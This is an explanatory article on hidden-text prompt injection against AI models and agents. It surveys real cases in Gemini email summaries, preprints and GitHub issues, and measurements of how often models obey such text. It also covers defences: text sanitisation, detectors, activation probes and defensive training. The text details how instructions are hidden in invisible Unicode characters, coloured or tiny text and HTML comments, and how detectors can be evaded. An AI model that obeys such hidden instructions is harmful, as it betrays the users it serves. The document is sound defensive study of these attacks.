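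In July 2025 Marco Figueroa of 0din, a bug-bounty programme for AI systems, described a flaw in Gemini for Google Workspace. An attacker styles part of an email so that it does not show. When the recipient asks Gemini to summarize the email, Gemini follows the hidden instructions, so the attacker can put a phishing message into a summary that seems to come from Google. Google had published a layered defence against prompt injection the month before. Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) reports that Figueroa compared such injections to the macros that once spread viruses through email attachments. Mott points out in *Investigation reveals Google Gemini for Workspace flaw that could have been exploited* that someone who did not want to read the email is unlikely to search it for invisible text.

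In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 preprints, research papers posted before peer review, contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive. The authors had written them in white or tiny letters, so a human reviewer would not notice them but would pass them on by pasting the paper into a chatbot. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) cites studies in which hidden instructions changed the scores, decisions and comments that language models gave. According to Aiersilan and colleagues, the chairs of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, have since announced hidden watermarks in the material for reviewers, to catch those who submitted a chatbot's reply as their own.

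Markup seems to be a far more common hiding place for injections than invisible characters. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injections, found by searching 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional sources for common injection phrases. About 70 percent were in places browsers never display, such as comments, metadata and the headers that accompany a page. Of the injections in displayable parts of pages that were still present to check, 92 percent were invisible, most often because of the text's colour.

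*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examines GitHub, where agents sort bug reports and review proposed changes. GitHub never displays HTML comments, but an agent that receives the raw text gets them. In July 2026 someone sent Google's Gemini CLI project an ordinary-looking bug report containing an HTML comment that told the project's agent to expose an access token. Nakibly and Babo also searched the introductory pages of two million popular projects for all kinds of hidden text. They found instructions for AI systems in 107 projects, 105 of which used HTML comments. Invisible characters appeared on 1,777 pages, almost always for legitimate reasons such as emoji or Persian spelling, and only one page used them to instruct an agent.

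### The Reverse CAPTCHA test

Researchers knew that displayed text could differ from stored text before chatbots became popular. In *Trojan Source* (2021), Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson used direction controls to show human reviewers different program code from what the compiler processed. In *Bad Characters* (2022), Boucher and colleagues misled language-processing systems with invisible characters, look-alike letters and similar changes. In January 2024, Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT followed instructions written in tag characters. Later that year, Johann Rehberger used tag characters in an attack that extracted private data through Microsoft Copilot.

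In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how readily models follow instructions hidden from people. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions, each with a correct answer and a hidden instruction to give a different one. The hidden text used either tag characters or a code made of two zero-width characters. Some prompts did not mention the hidden text, some listed the characters present, and others explained the whole code. One version of the full explanation came with a more aggressive hidden instruction. Graves ran every case with and without a tool for running Python programs, and collected 8,308 answers from five models.

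| Model | Followed hidden text, no tool | Followed hidden text, with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The tool matters because a model can write a short program that turns the hidden characters back into letters, instead of decoding them from its tokens. But these percentages average over all four levels of help, and three of the four included a statement that the input contained a hidden message. Without any hint, models followed the hidden text in at most 1.1 percent of cases without the tool, and in 0 to 11 percent with it. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus followed text hidden in tag characters every time.

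The high figures therefore show what a model can decode when its prompt tells it to. An outsider who controls only an email or a web page usually cannot add such a hint to the prompt. Graves considers a stronger attacker who can, for example by supplying the description of a tool the agent uses, so the higher figures matter for operators who install tools from strangers.

The low figures are not very reassuring, because Graves counted an answer as following the hidden text only if it gave the hidden answer alone. The hidden instruction also contradicted a simple visible question. A model may be more likely to follow a request that only adds something to an answer or starts a second task.

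With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed instructions encoded in zero-width characters in about 70 percent of cases, but it almost never followed instructions encoded in tag characters. Graves suggests that the companies' tokenizers differ. A simpler explanation for GPT-5.2 is that OpenAI removes tag characters before the model receives them. When Li, Eichler and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a document containing their 130 characters, it returned 33. If the test included all 97 of Unicode's tag characters, a filter that removed only those would leave 33.

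### Later tests and vendors' decisions

Aiersilan and colleagues tested newer models with a tool they built for teachers. It hides a request in an assignment, so that a student who pastes the assignment into a chatbot and submits the reply also submits a telltale line. They wrote the request in tag characters and gave the models no hints. In 12 trials per model up to the end of July 2026, Claude models up to version 4, Gemini and Grok 4 Fast added the line every time, while the latest GPT-5 models never did. In August, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash each added it in all six trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did not add it, and Claude Opus 5 warned the user that the message contained hidden instructions that it had not followed.

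The Claude 4 result contradicts Graves, who found almost no compliance without hints. This may be partly because the request hidden in the assignments is longer, harmless, and only adds a line to the answer. In both tests the hidden text was inside the visible question or assignment, so neither shows how often a model would follow such text in a web page it had retrieved. Aiersilan and colleagues' July ratings of the models are less firm than the August tests because they combine the group's own measurements with other people's reports. The August tests were small, but they show that a model can follow tag characters without help.

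Meta's Llama 3 and 4 and some Mistral models did not respond to the tag characters, which Aiersilan and colleagues attribute to their tokenizers losing them. That would be surprising, since Li, Eichler and colleagues found that the tokenizers of Mistral 7B and an open copy of Llama kept the characters, though those models are older. The models may instead have received the characters but been unable to interpret them. An operator cannot tell which happened from the lack of response alone and should check the tokens.

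Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported the problem to all the major vendors. He writes in *Amp Code* that OpenAI seems to be the only one to have fixed it in its models or API. Anthropic did not intend to fix it, as far as he knew when he wrote *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*. FireTail's 2025 tests nevertheless found Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot resistant and Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek vulnerable, according to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*. Results for Claude seem to depend on the version and the hidden request.

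Google declined to fix the problem in Gemini. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes a calendar invitation with an innocent title such as "Meeting" whose hidden tag characters change what Gemini tells the user about the event. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* reports that Google called this social engineering and left the responsibility with the user. That argument is weak because a victim of social engineering usually has something suspicious to notice, and here the user has nothing. The case for leaving other invisible characters to application developers is better, because developers know whether their users write languages that need them, such as Persian or Hindi. Tag characters have so few other uses that vendors could remove them with little effect on legitimate text.

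### Giving every reader the same text

Application developers can close most of this gap themselves, in four steps.

1. Remove invisible characters, or replace them with visible labels, as soon as the text arrives and before a person, a detector or the model reads it. Include titles, file names and other small fields. Relying on the detector instead would be risky, because the published results for zero-width text do not separate it from other disguises.

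2. Convert pages, emails and documents to what a person would see. Deleting tags is not enough. A browser can load the page and report the final style of each piece of text, so that the software keeps only the visible parts. Then repeat the first step, because HTML can spell an invisible character as a numeric code that becomes the character only when a program parses the page.

3. Show the reviewer the exact text that the model will receive, in plain letters and after serialization, and highlight anything that the original page did not display. The reviewer's window must not interpret markup. Oasis Security (2026) found that a specially written link could fill Claude's prompt box with text inside HTML tags. The box showed only a short, harmless request, but pressing Enter sent all of it.

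4. Clean the model's output too. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* recommends removing tag characters both before and after the model runs, because a model can also write them, and an attacker can use them to carry private data out unseen.

The second step is the hardest to do completely. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a browser defence that checks the style of each piece of text, but its prototype concentrates on transparency and font size. Of the cases Khodayari and colleagues found, 20 used transparency and 1,358 used tiny text, while 2,397 used colour or contrast and 1,860 covered the text. These figures overlap because many pages combined several methods, but a filter that ignores colour would still miss a large share. *CrackedPDFs* also mentions attacks in which a font draws one letter while the file stores another. Reading the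 letters from an image of the page would defeat this trick, though it is slower and introduces reading errors.

Khodayari and colleagues found that the format of a page affects how often models follow injected instructions. They gave 13 models the same 100 injected pages in four forms and asked for a summary. Models followed the injection in 3.9 percent of runs when a program had reduced the page to plain text, and in 1.1 percent when they received the HTML or a snapshot of the rendered page. The rate was 0.2 percent with the full server response, including its headers. The researchers think markup helps a model recognize hidden text. Raw HTML is still not a good defence, because the longer inputs exceeded some models' limits, and about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the full-response runs ended in errors.

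On GitHub, removing HTML comments before the agent reads the text is simpler. Nakibly and Babo used simulated tools to test five current models on the 43 attacks they had found in bug reports and proposed changes. The smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, followed eight of the attacks and the others followed none. After the researchers removed HTML comments, no model followed any. All 43 attacks were in comments, the only hiding place the search covered in those texts, so the test does not show how well the filter would work against other hidden text. Removing comments also helped the models that had resisted the attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 had given no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, which stopped the legitimate work along with the attack, and with comments removed it gave no answer in only 6.

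### What stripping breaks

A filter that deletes every invisible character would damage ordinary text. Graves recommends targeting the patterns that hidden messages use instead of whole categories. The following rules are narrower and keep most legitimate uses:

| Characters | Damage if the filter removes all of them | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | the flags of England, Scotland and Wales become black flags | keep only in a complete flag sequence |
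| Zero-width joiner | family emoji split into separate people; some Indic letters change form | keep between emoji, or in scripts that need it |
| Zero-width non-joiner | some Persian letters join when they should stay apart | keep single ones between letters of such scripts |
| Variation selectors | some emoji become plain symbols; rare forms of East Asian characters are lost | keep one after a character that it can modify |
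| Direction controls | mixed Arabic and English may appear in the wrong order | keep where both directions occur, without overrides |

An attacker could still spread a coded message across the positions that these rules allow. The message would have to be long, and the model would have to decode it. Graves's models rarely did so without a hint. A program that processes only English source code can reject all of these characters outside quoted text.

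The damage also depends on where the cleaned text goes. If the filter changes only the model's copy, the model receives a few Persian words misspelled because their non-joiners are missing, but a person still sees the original text. If an agent edits the document and saves the cleaned copy, the errors become permanent.

Removing hidden markup can remove useful text. Descriptions of images for blind users are invisible to most readers but useful to a model, so it may be better to keep them and label them clearly for the reviewer. On GitHub, about two thirds of the hidden texts for AI systems in bug reports, proposed changes and comments came from projects coordinating their own agents, for example to record which agent had taken a task. Stripping HTML comments disables this coordination. Nakibly and Babo recommend accepting such notes only from the project's own accounts, since anyone who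 can comment can write a similar one.

### Why the reviewer is a weak last check

People who are shown the hidden text may still miss the attacks in it. Nakibly and Babo found hidden text in about 4.9 million of 142.7 million GitHub items after filtering out the routine marks of known programs. They confirmed attacks in only 43 of them, about one in 114,000. A reviewer who received an alert for every item with hidden text would soon stop reading the alerts carefully. Removing the text automatically makes more sense than asking a person to judge it, except where the project needs hidden notes.

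An agent that sorts bug reports usually runs as soon as someone files one, before any maintainer has looked at it. Closing a report does not remove its text, and 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact when the researchers checked in November 2026. A team that wants a person to check each report first has to delay the agent. It could delay only the agents that can run commands or read secrets, and let the others work on cleaned text immediately.

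## Choosing between a separate detector and the model's own signals

Cleaning up text closes reading gaps one at a time, but an operator who runs the protected model can avoid most of them at once by also using that model as the detector. Same-model detection either asks the model about the text or reads its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. If detection works from the same tokens the model received, no second tokenizer, length limit or clean-up rule can cause a difference. However, whatever makes the model follow an injection may also make same-model detection miss it. A separate detector may catch such an attack, though it may also read the text differently.

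### The chance that an attack gets past both

An injection takes effect only if the detector misses it and the model follows it. Suppose detector A misses 5 percent of attacks and the model follows all the ones it misses, while detector B misses 20 percent and the model follows a tenth of the ones it misses. A then lets through 5 effective attacks in 100 and B only 2, although B's miss rate is four times as high.

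Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that judge the same input. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each layer lets an attack through, the chance that both do is

p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here φ is the correlation between the two failures. It is 0 if a failure of one layer gives no information about the other, and 1 if they always fail together. For two detectors that each miss 10 percent of attacks, the square root is 0.09:

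| φ | Calculation | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 + 0 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 10% |

The second detector reduces misses tenfold in the first row, roughly halves them in the second, and achieves nothing in the third.

The formula also works for a detector and the model behind it, with p₂ as the share of attacks that the model follows. If the detector misses 10 percent of attacks and the model follows 40 percent, 4 percent would take effect if the failures were independent. If the model follows every attack that the detector misses, 10 percent take effect, yet φ is only 0.41. That is the maximum for these rates, because φ can reach 1 only when the two rates are equal. A moderate φ can therefore be the worst case, so comparing the joint rates directly is safer.

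The formula also works only if the layers judge the same input, so it no longer predicts the result when one layer rewrites the text before passing it on. False alarms are also hard to predict from separate tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around one model, and together they refused 83 percent of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60 percent predicted from separate measurements.

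Attackers can look for inputs that get past both layers, so they may succeed more often than a low joint miss rate on a fixed test suggests. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that if a monitor is right 99 percent of the time, attackers can exploit the other 1 percent.

### Why separately built detectors fail together

φ is not necessarily zero when different people built the two layers. Designers of critical software once hoped to gain reliability by having several teams write the same program and comparing the results. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such programs fail independently. They found that programs written separately from one specification failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. One reason this can happen is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

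Layers that check AI agents can have the same problem. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found that two language-model judges that each missed 10.5 percent of dangerous agent actions still missed 5.2 percent when combined, while a judge combined with a layer of fixed rules missed 1.3 percent. Yang also cites two 2025 studies, by Goel and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, that found correlated errors in language models from different vendors. Buying the detector from another company therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the model's.

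Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much of the overlap comes from the attacks themselves. They searched for prompts that would get harmful answers past each safeguard around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. The average correlation between pairs of safeguards, excluding the strongest one, was 0.585, and it fell to 0.171 once they accounted for how readily the unprotected model answered each harmful request. They optimized the prompts separately for each safeguard, so the correlations show that the same requests tend to get past different safeguards, but they don't show that a single prompt gets past two.

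Prompt injection may have a similar pattern. A detector can easily flag text that tells the model to ignore all previous instructions, and a well-trained model can easily refuse to follow it. A polite request that fits the surrounding document may be hard for both to recognize as an attack. Their failures could therefore be correlated even if they share no code, training data or tokenizer.

### Asking the model and checking a known answer

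The simplest same-model method is to ask the model whether the text contains instructions that the user did not give. This requires no access to the model's weights. However, the question and the suspect text enter the same context, so an injection that can change the model's behavior may also change its answer.

*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared nine detectors, including PromptArmor, which asks a language model in this way. PromptArmor flagged 1.3 percent of harmless texts, missed 45.9 percent of attacks, and took about one second per text. In this test, as in Liu's, the model answering the question can differ from the protected model, so neither test measures how often the same model both gives the wrong answer and follows the injection.

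A known-answer check tests what the text does to the model. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, describe it as inserting a known key and checking whether the model preserves it. It works like this:

1. The software makes up a random key, such as `marlin-4821`.
2. It tells the model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, then adds the suspect text.
3. If the reply lacks the key, the software concludes that the text diverted the model and flags it.

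A known-answer check comes closer to testing what matters, because the model fails to repeat a key when the text overrides the instruction to do so. But an injection may add a task without stopping the model from repeating the key, or it may work only with the user's actual request, which the check leaves out. DataSentinel uses a model trained for this kind of check. In Zou and colleagues' tests, it missed 10.4 percent of attacks and flagged almost no short harmless texts, but it flagged practically every harmless text in two collections of long documents. It took about 0.75 seconds per text. An operator who cannot access the weights can still run a plain known-answer check, but should try it on long documents first.

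### Reading activations and attention

The other methods need access to the model's weights. A language model processes its input in dozens of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number in that list by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. This very small classifier works only if the model's computation already separates the two classes.

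PIShield uses the model's activations for the last token of the text. Zou and colleagues trained it on 10,000 clean texts, from an instruction dataset and Wikipedia, and 10,000 texts with inserted instructions. They fitted one probe per layer and kept the one that best classified a held-out fifth of the examples. On average over several test collections, PIShield flagged 0.5 percent of harmless texts and missed 1.4 percent of attacks. It did not work on a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, which suggests that the probe relies on the model's ability to recognize an instruction.

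By default, PIShield passes the outside text through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. If the protected model is a different one, PIShield is a separate detector with its own tokenizer and can have a reading gap. Even with the same model, the probe uses a pass over the outside text alone, while the protected model processes that text along with the user's task and the rest of the context. PIShield also detects instructions in general, so Zou and colleagues expect false alarms on documents that legitimately contain them, such as recipes and manuals.

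Attention Tracker measures how the model weighs the user's task against the outside text. Each layer has several attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. The shares that a head assigns add up to 1. For each selected head, the method takes the shares at the last token before the reply and computes

focus = share on the task ÷ (share on the task + share on the outside text).

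If a head puts 0.30 of its attention on the task, 0.10 on the outside text and the rest on formatting tokens, its focus is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If an injection changes the first two figures to 0.08 and 0.32, focus falls to 0.20. The attack score is 1 minus the average focus, so with this head alone it would rise from 0.25 to 0.80. The method uses only heads whose focus dropped sharply on a small set of sample injections.

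Attention Tracker flagged 99 and 98 percent of the harmless texts in Zou and colleagues' two collections of long documents, probably because a long document has many tokens, and their shares of attention can add up to a large total even if no single token gets much. An operator could set a separate threshold for long inputs, but would have to test whether attacks still score higher than harmless documents of the same length.

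### Five signals on two models

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five internal signals on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They used 2,000 attacks per model and 1,000 harmless texts. Every prompt gave a trusted task first, then the outside content. Qwen followed 800 of the attacks and Gemma followed 569. A language model judged the responses twice, with a further check when the judgments disagreed or were uncertain.

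The measure for each signal was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, with a tie counting as half. For example, if three harmless texts score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two attacks score 0.5 and 0.9, the attack scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect detector would get 1.

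Gupta and Tembey calculated it separately for the attacks that the model followed and those it resisted, against the same harmless texts:

| Signal | What it measures | Qwen, followed | Qwen, resisted | Gemma, followed | Gemma, resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | whether an injection is present | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | whether concepts such as "injection" or "fraud" are active | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
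| Attention Tracker | how far attention moves to the outside text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probe | how much the model represents the outside text as a system message | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | whether an agent has just received an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

Over all the attacks on Qwen, PIShield and Attention Tracker scored almost the same, at 0.793 and 0.794, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them as equals. But PIShield was much better on attacks that Qwen resisted, with an average score of 0.856 compared with 0.475 for Attention Tracker. On attacks that Qwen followed, Attention Tracker was much better, averaging 0.808 compared with 0.594 for PIShield.

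These differences affect φ. With a single threshold on Qwen, PIShield will probably miss a larger share of the attacks that take effect than of those that fail anyway, so its misses coincide with the model's failures and φ is positive. Attention Tracker's misses tend to fall on attacks that Qwen resists, which makes φ negative. AUROC can't give the size of φ, because it averages over all thresholds and an operator uses only one.

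Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection produces a strong sign of recognition and is also easier for the model to reject. A subtler one may be harder to recognize and still shape the response. Models also sometimes recognize an injection and act on it anyway. Attention Tracker may do better on successful attacks because a model has to use the outside text to follow the injection.

Gupta and Tembey's results don't refute PIShield's published miss rate, because they tested it under different conditions. They gave it the whole prompt, which always contains a legitimate instruction, whereas Zou and colleagues gave it only the outside text. Gupta and Tembey also fitted it on 680 pairs of clean and injected texts, far fewer than Zou and colleagues used. They replaced 53 failed attacks on Qwen and 234 on Gemma with strengthened versions that worked, so the 800 and 569 successes are not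 natural success rates. The successful attacks may also differ from the others in wording or length, which could account for some of the gap. Every gap went in the same direction on both models, but Gupta and Tembey tested only two models of similar size and one prompt format.

BASIS, Qin and colleagues' method, computes the focus ratio for every attention head and trains two probes on the results. One estimates whether the text contains an injection, and the other whether the model will follow it. BASIS refuses the input only if it predicts both, so the model can still summarize an email containing a clumsy injection that it predicts the model won't follow. According to Gupta and Tembey, the first probe separated clean from injected inputs perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but reached only 0.707 at separating successful attacks from failed ones, compared with 0.953 for the second probe.

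The gain in completed tasks comes with a risk, because BASIS lets through injections that its second probe predicts the model will resist. If the probe is wrong, the model may follow the injection. In a multi-step agent, the injection would also stay in the context, and a prediction about one response may not hold for later ones. An operator could reduce this risk by deleting the flagged text once the model has responded, if later steps don't need it.

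### Probes that learn the wrong thing

A probe learns whatever best separates its training examples, which may not be the presence of an attack. If all the harmless examples come from Wikipedia and all the attacks from a list of chat prompts, a probe can get a perfect score by recognizing Wikipedia. Length and position cause similar problems if, for example, the attacks always make a text longer or always appear at its end.

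Gupta and Tembey cite two warnings about probes. Max Fomin found that probes can recognize which dataset a text comes from, and that they perform substantially worse on datasets left out of training. Yanhang Li and colleagues examined an injection probe and found that the length, position or visual appearance of the text could explain its main score. Alotaibi and Ahmed trained a probe on an early layer of their model to recognize harmful prompts, and it separated two collections of harmless text better than it separated harmful text from harmless text.

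PIShield's training set avoids the simplest version of the problem, because Zou and colleagues inserted attacks into the same kinds of text that served as clean examples. They also tested PIShield on collections that were not in its training data. But the inserted instructions all came from one dataset, so the attack wording varied less than one might expect from 10,000 examples.

A tester can look for such shortcuts in three ways:

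1. Leave out one source of text at a time, train on the others and test on the one left out.
2. Pair each attack with a harmless text of the same source, length and layout. Instead of the injection, put an ordinary sentence in the same position.
3. Train a second classifier on length and source alone. If it does almost as well as the probe, the probe's score says little about attacks.

### What developers report about cost and upkeep

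A probe that reads the protected model's activations adds very little computation, because the model produces them anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests, gives the example of a probe on all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B, with 4,096 numbers per layer. It needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token, several orders of magnitude fewer than a small separate classifier.

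PIShield took 0.033 seconds per text in Zou and colleagues' tests, against about 0.012 for the small separate detectors from ProtectAI and Meta. PIShield is slower because it makes its own pass through a model with 8 billion parameters, not because of its probe. An operator saves that time only by training a probe on the pass that the protected model makes anyway. Fast software for running models also usually does not return the attention shares that attention measures need, so Gupta and Tembey had to switch to a version that does.

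The evidence on false alarms and robustness comes mostly from related tasks. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* resisted known jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, about as well as specially trained classifiers did. Their threshold refused only 0.1 percent of ordinary conversations. But those probes look for dangerous subjects in chemistry, biology and similar fields. An injection can be about anything, so that rate may be harder to reach when detecting injections.

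Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also describes probes as a way to detect misuse with little compute, but reports that they are fragile when inputs change. Probes trained on short inputs did not generalize to long ones, which matters for agents because their contexts often fill up with documents, emails and earlier tool results. An operator should train and test a probe on contexts as long as the agent's.

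Updating the protected model can also disrupt a probe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that ordinary updates shifted the false-positive rate of unchanged probes at their existing threshold, while AUROC barely moved. If an update doubled a false-positive rate of 1 percent, false alarms would stop about 7 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, twice as many as before. Checking AUROC after an update would miss most of these failures. Estimating the false-positive rate from a trusted set of harmless prompts detected most of them, so an operator should keep such a set and reset the threshold after every update.

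A separate detector doesn't need this recalibration because its scores don't depend on the model behind it. Its joint miss rate may still change, since an updated model may follow different attacks.

Studies disagree on how well detectors withstand attackers who know how they work. Zou and colleagues gave an attacker full access to PIShield and the model, then used a search procedure to adjust each injection to avoid detection while still controlling the response. PIShield missed at most 2 percent of the resulting injections. Zou and colleagues suggest that the two aims conflict because an injection that controls the model better is also easier to detect. This argument for same-model detection is plausible, but the search ran for only 100 steps per attack on 100 samples from each of four collections. Nasr and colleagues used a stronger search and defeated most of the published detectors they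 tested.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a probe on a middle layer of Vicuna blocked 89 percent of plain harmful requests but none of 100 requests that a search had disguised in fluent text. The disguise moved the probe's scores into the range of harmless prompts. A separate guard model with 8 billion parameters blocked 96 percent of the disguised requests. These were jailbreaks rather than injections, and Vicuna is an old model, but here a separate detector caught attacks that a probe on the model's own activations missed. Another kind of attack still succeeded against the guard model in 19 percent of attempts.

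### Counting the overlap

Because Liu's benchmark and PIDS-Bench include no protected model, an operator has to measure the overlap on a test copy of the agent:

1. Set the detector's threshold on harmless text from ordinary use.
2. Run several hundred varied attacks through the agent, with the detector logging its decisions but not blocking anything.
3. For each attack, record whether the detector flagged it and whether the agent carried out the injected instruction.
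4. Compare detectors by the number of attacks that got past both, at the same false-positive rate.

Suppose that 1,000 attacks give these counts:

| | Agent followed | Agent resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Detector missed | 46 | 54 |
| Detector flagged | 54 | 846 |

In this example, the detector and the agent each fail on 10 percent of attacks, and 4.6 percent get past both. φ is the product of the two counts on the diagonal minus the product of the other two, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. This gives (46 × 846 − 54 × 54) ÷ √(100 × 900 × 100 × 900), or 0.4.

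If there are no joint misses in 300 attacks, the true joint-miss rate could still be about 1 percent, as with a clean run of a firewall test. The result also depends on which attacks are tested, so they should include subtle ones that resemble ordinary requests.

### Which detector for which system

The table assumes that the operator has already cleaned the text and placed the detector after serialization. The times are rough figures from Zou and colleagues' tests and depend on the hardware and text length. A system has a high tolerance for false alarms if, for example, a person can quickly release a blocked text.

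| Access to weights | Extra time per text | Tolerance for false alarms | Choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | about 0.01 s | low | a small separate detector trained on similar text | reading gaps; may miss subtle attacks that the model follows |
| No | about 1 s | low | ask a language model, giving it the user's request | an injection may change the answer; PromptArmor missed 46% of attacks |
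| No | about 1 s | high, or short texts only | a known-answer check | misses injections that leave the key intact; DataSentinel flagged nearly all long documents |
| Yes | almost none | low | a linear probe on the protected model's own pass | may learn the dataset; needs a new threshold after each model update |
| Yes | little, if the software returns attention shares | low, and refusing a whole task is costly | two probes, for presence and for success | admits injections that it expects to fail |
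| Yes | little, if the software returns attention shares | high, or short texts only | an attention measure | Attention Tracker flagged nearly all long documents |
| Yes | about 0.01 s | high | a probe and a separate detector, blocking if either flags the text | false alarms add up; the two may still miss the same attacks |

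## Training the model to enforce the rule itself

A detector only classifies text, and other software must then act on the result. A model trained to refuse instructions from people who have no authority to give them needs no detector. The program that acts on the text also decides whose instructions count, much as a database applies its own grammar to a prepared statement, so there is no second parser whose interpretation could differ. Unlike the database's fixed grammar, however, the model's rule is learned from examples.

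### Ranking instructions by source

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy. The operator's system message ranks above the user's messages, which rank above the output of tools. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains a request for a copy of the inbox, the model should write the summary and ignore that request.

StruQ (2024) and SecAlign (2025), both by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, make the separation more explicit. The software puts the instruction and the outside text in two marked parts of the prompt, and the developers train the model to follow instructions only from the instruction part. StruQ trains the model on prompts with an injection in the data, using the answer to the legitimate instruction as the target. SecAlign trains it on pairs of answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection,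 and raises the probability of the first relative to the second.

Such training can make an agent less useful. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to change a password without further help from the user. The original model gets the verification code through its tools and finishes the task, but after defensive training it stops and asks the user for the code. *RAISED* suggests that the training repeatedly penalizes following directions in tool outputs and rarely rewards following legitimate ones. Tool outputs often contain legitimate directions, so a model that ignores all directions in them would resist injections but fail at much of its work.

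### Training on the model's own clean runs

RAISED tries to avoid this by using the model's behavior without an attack as the target for its behavior under attack. It works in four steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model writes small simulated tasks, each with tools, data, a user's request and a program that checks the result. Many of the tasks require the agent to follow directions in a tool's output.
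2. The frozen copy attempts each task. For the runs it keeps, the software records the probabilities that the copy gave to possible next tokens at each point.
3. In a separate call, the frozen copy writes an injection and chooses where to put it in a tool's output. It does not receive the user's request.
4. A second copy, the student, processes the same runs with or without the injections. Training moves its probabilities towards the recorded ones.

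The training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If q(v) is the recorded probability of token v and p(v) is the student's, the divergence is

D = Σ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v)).

As a simplified example, suppose the frozen copy had only two options, continuing its answer with probability 0.99 or calling the email tool with probability 0.01. If an injection changes the student's probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40, D is about 0.46. If training brings them to 0.98 and 0.02, D falls to about 0.003. The student isn't trained to ignore all instructions in tool outputs, so it can still follow legitimate ones that the frozen copy followed.

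Dhouib and colleagues tested three open models on AgentDojo, comparing RAISED with Meta's detector Prompt Guard 2 and with SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign:

| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | none | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| | Prompt Guard 2 | 84.5% | 42.9% | 16.1% |
| | SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
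| | RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | none | 48.5% | 39.9% | 11.7% |
| | Prompt Guard 2 | 49.5% | 35.2% | 5.7% |
| | SecAlign++ | 50.2% | 47.7% | 4.0% |
| | RAISED | 50.2% | 46.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | none | 88.7% | 80.0% | 5.8% |
| | Prompt Guard 2 | 88.7% | 58.6% | 2.7% |
| | SecAlign++ | 88.7% | 84.2% | 1.9% |
| | RAISED | 87.3% | 84.1% | 0.9% |

On all three models, both kinds of training stopped more attacks than the detector and let the agent finish more tasks under attack. The detector reduced how many tasks the agent finished, probably because it discarded tool outputs that the agent needed. RAISED's advantage over SecAlign++ in finished tasks is clear only on Gemma. It is larger on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to follow helpful instructions from third parties. Without an attack, Gemma completed 60.0 percent of AgentDyn tasks after RAISED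 and 45.6 percent after SecAlign++.

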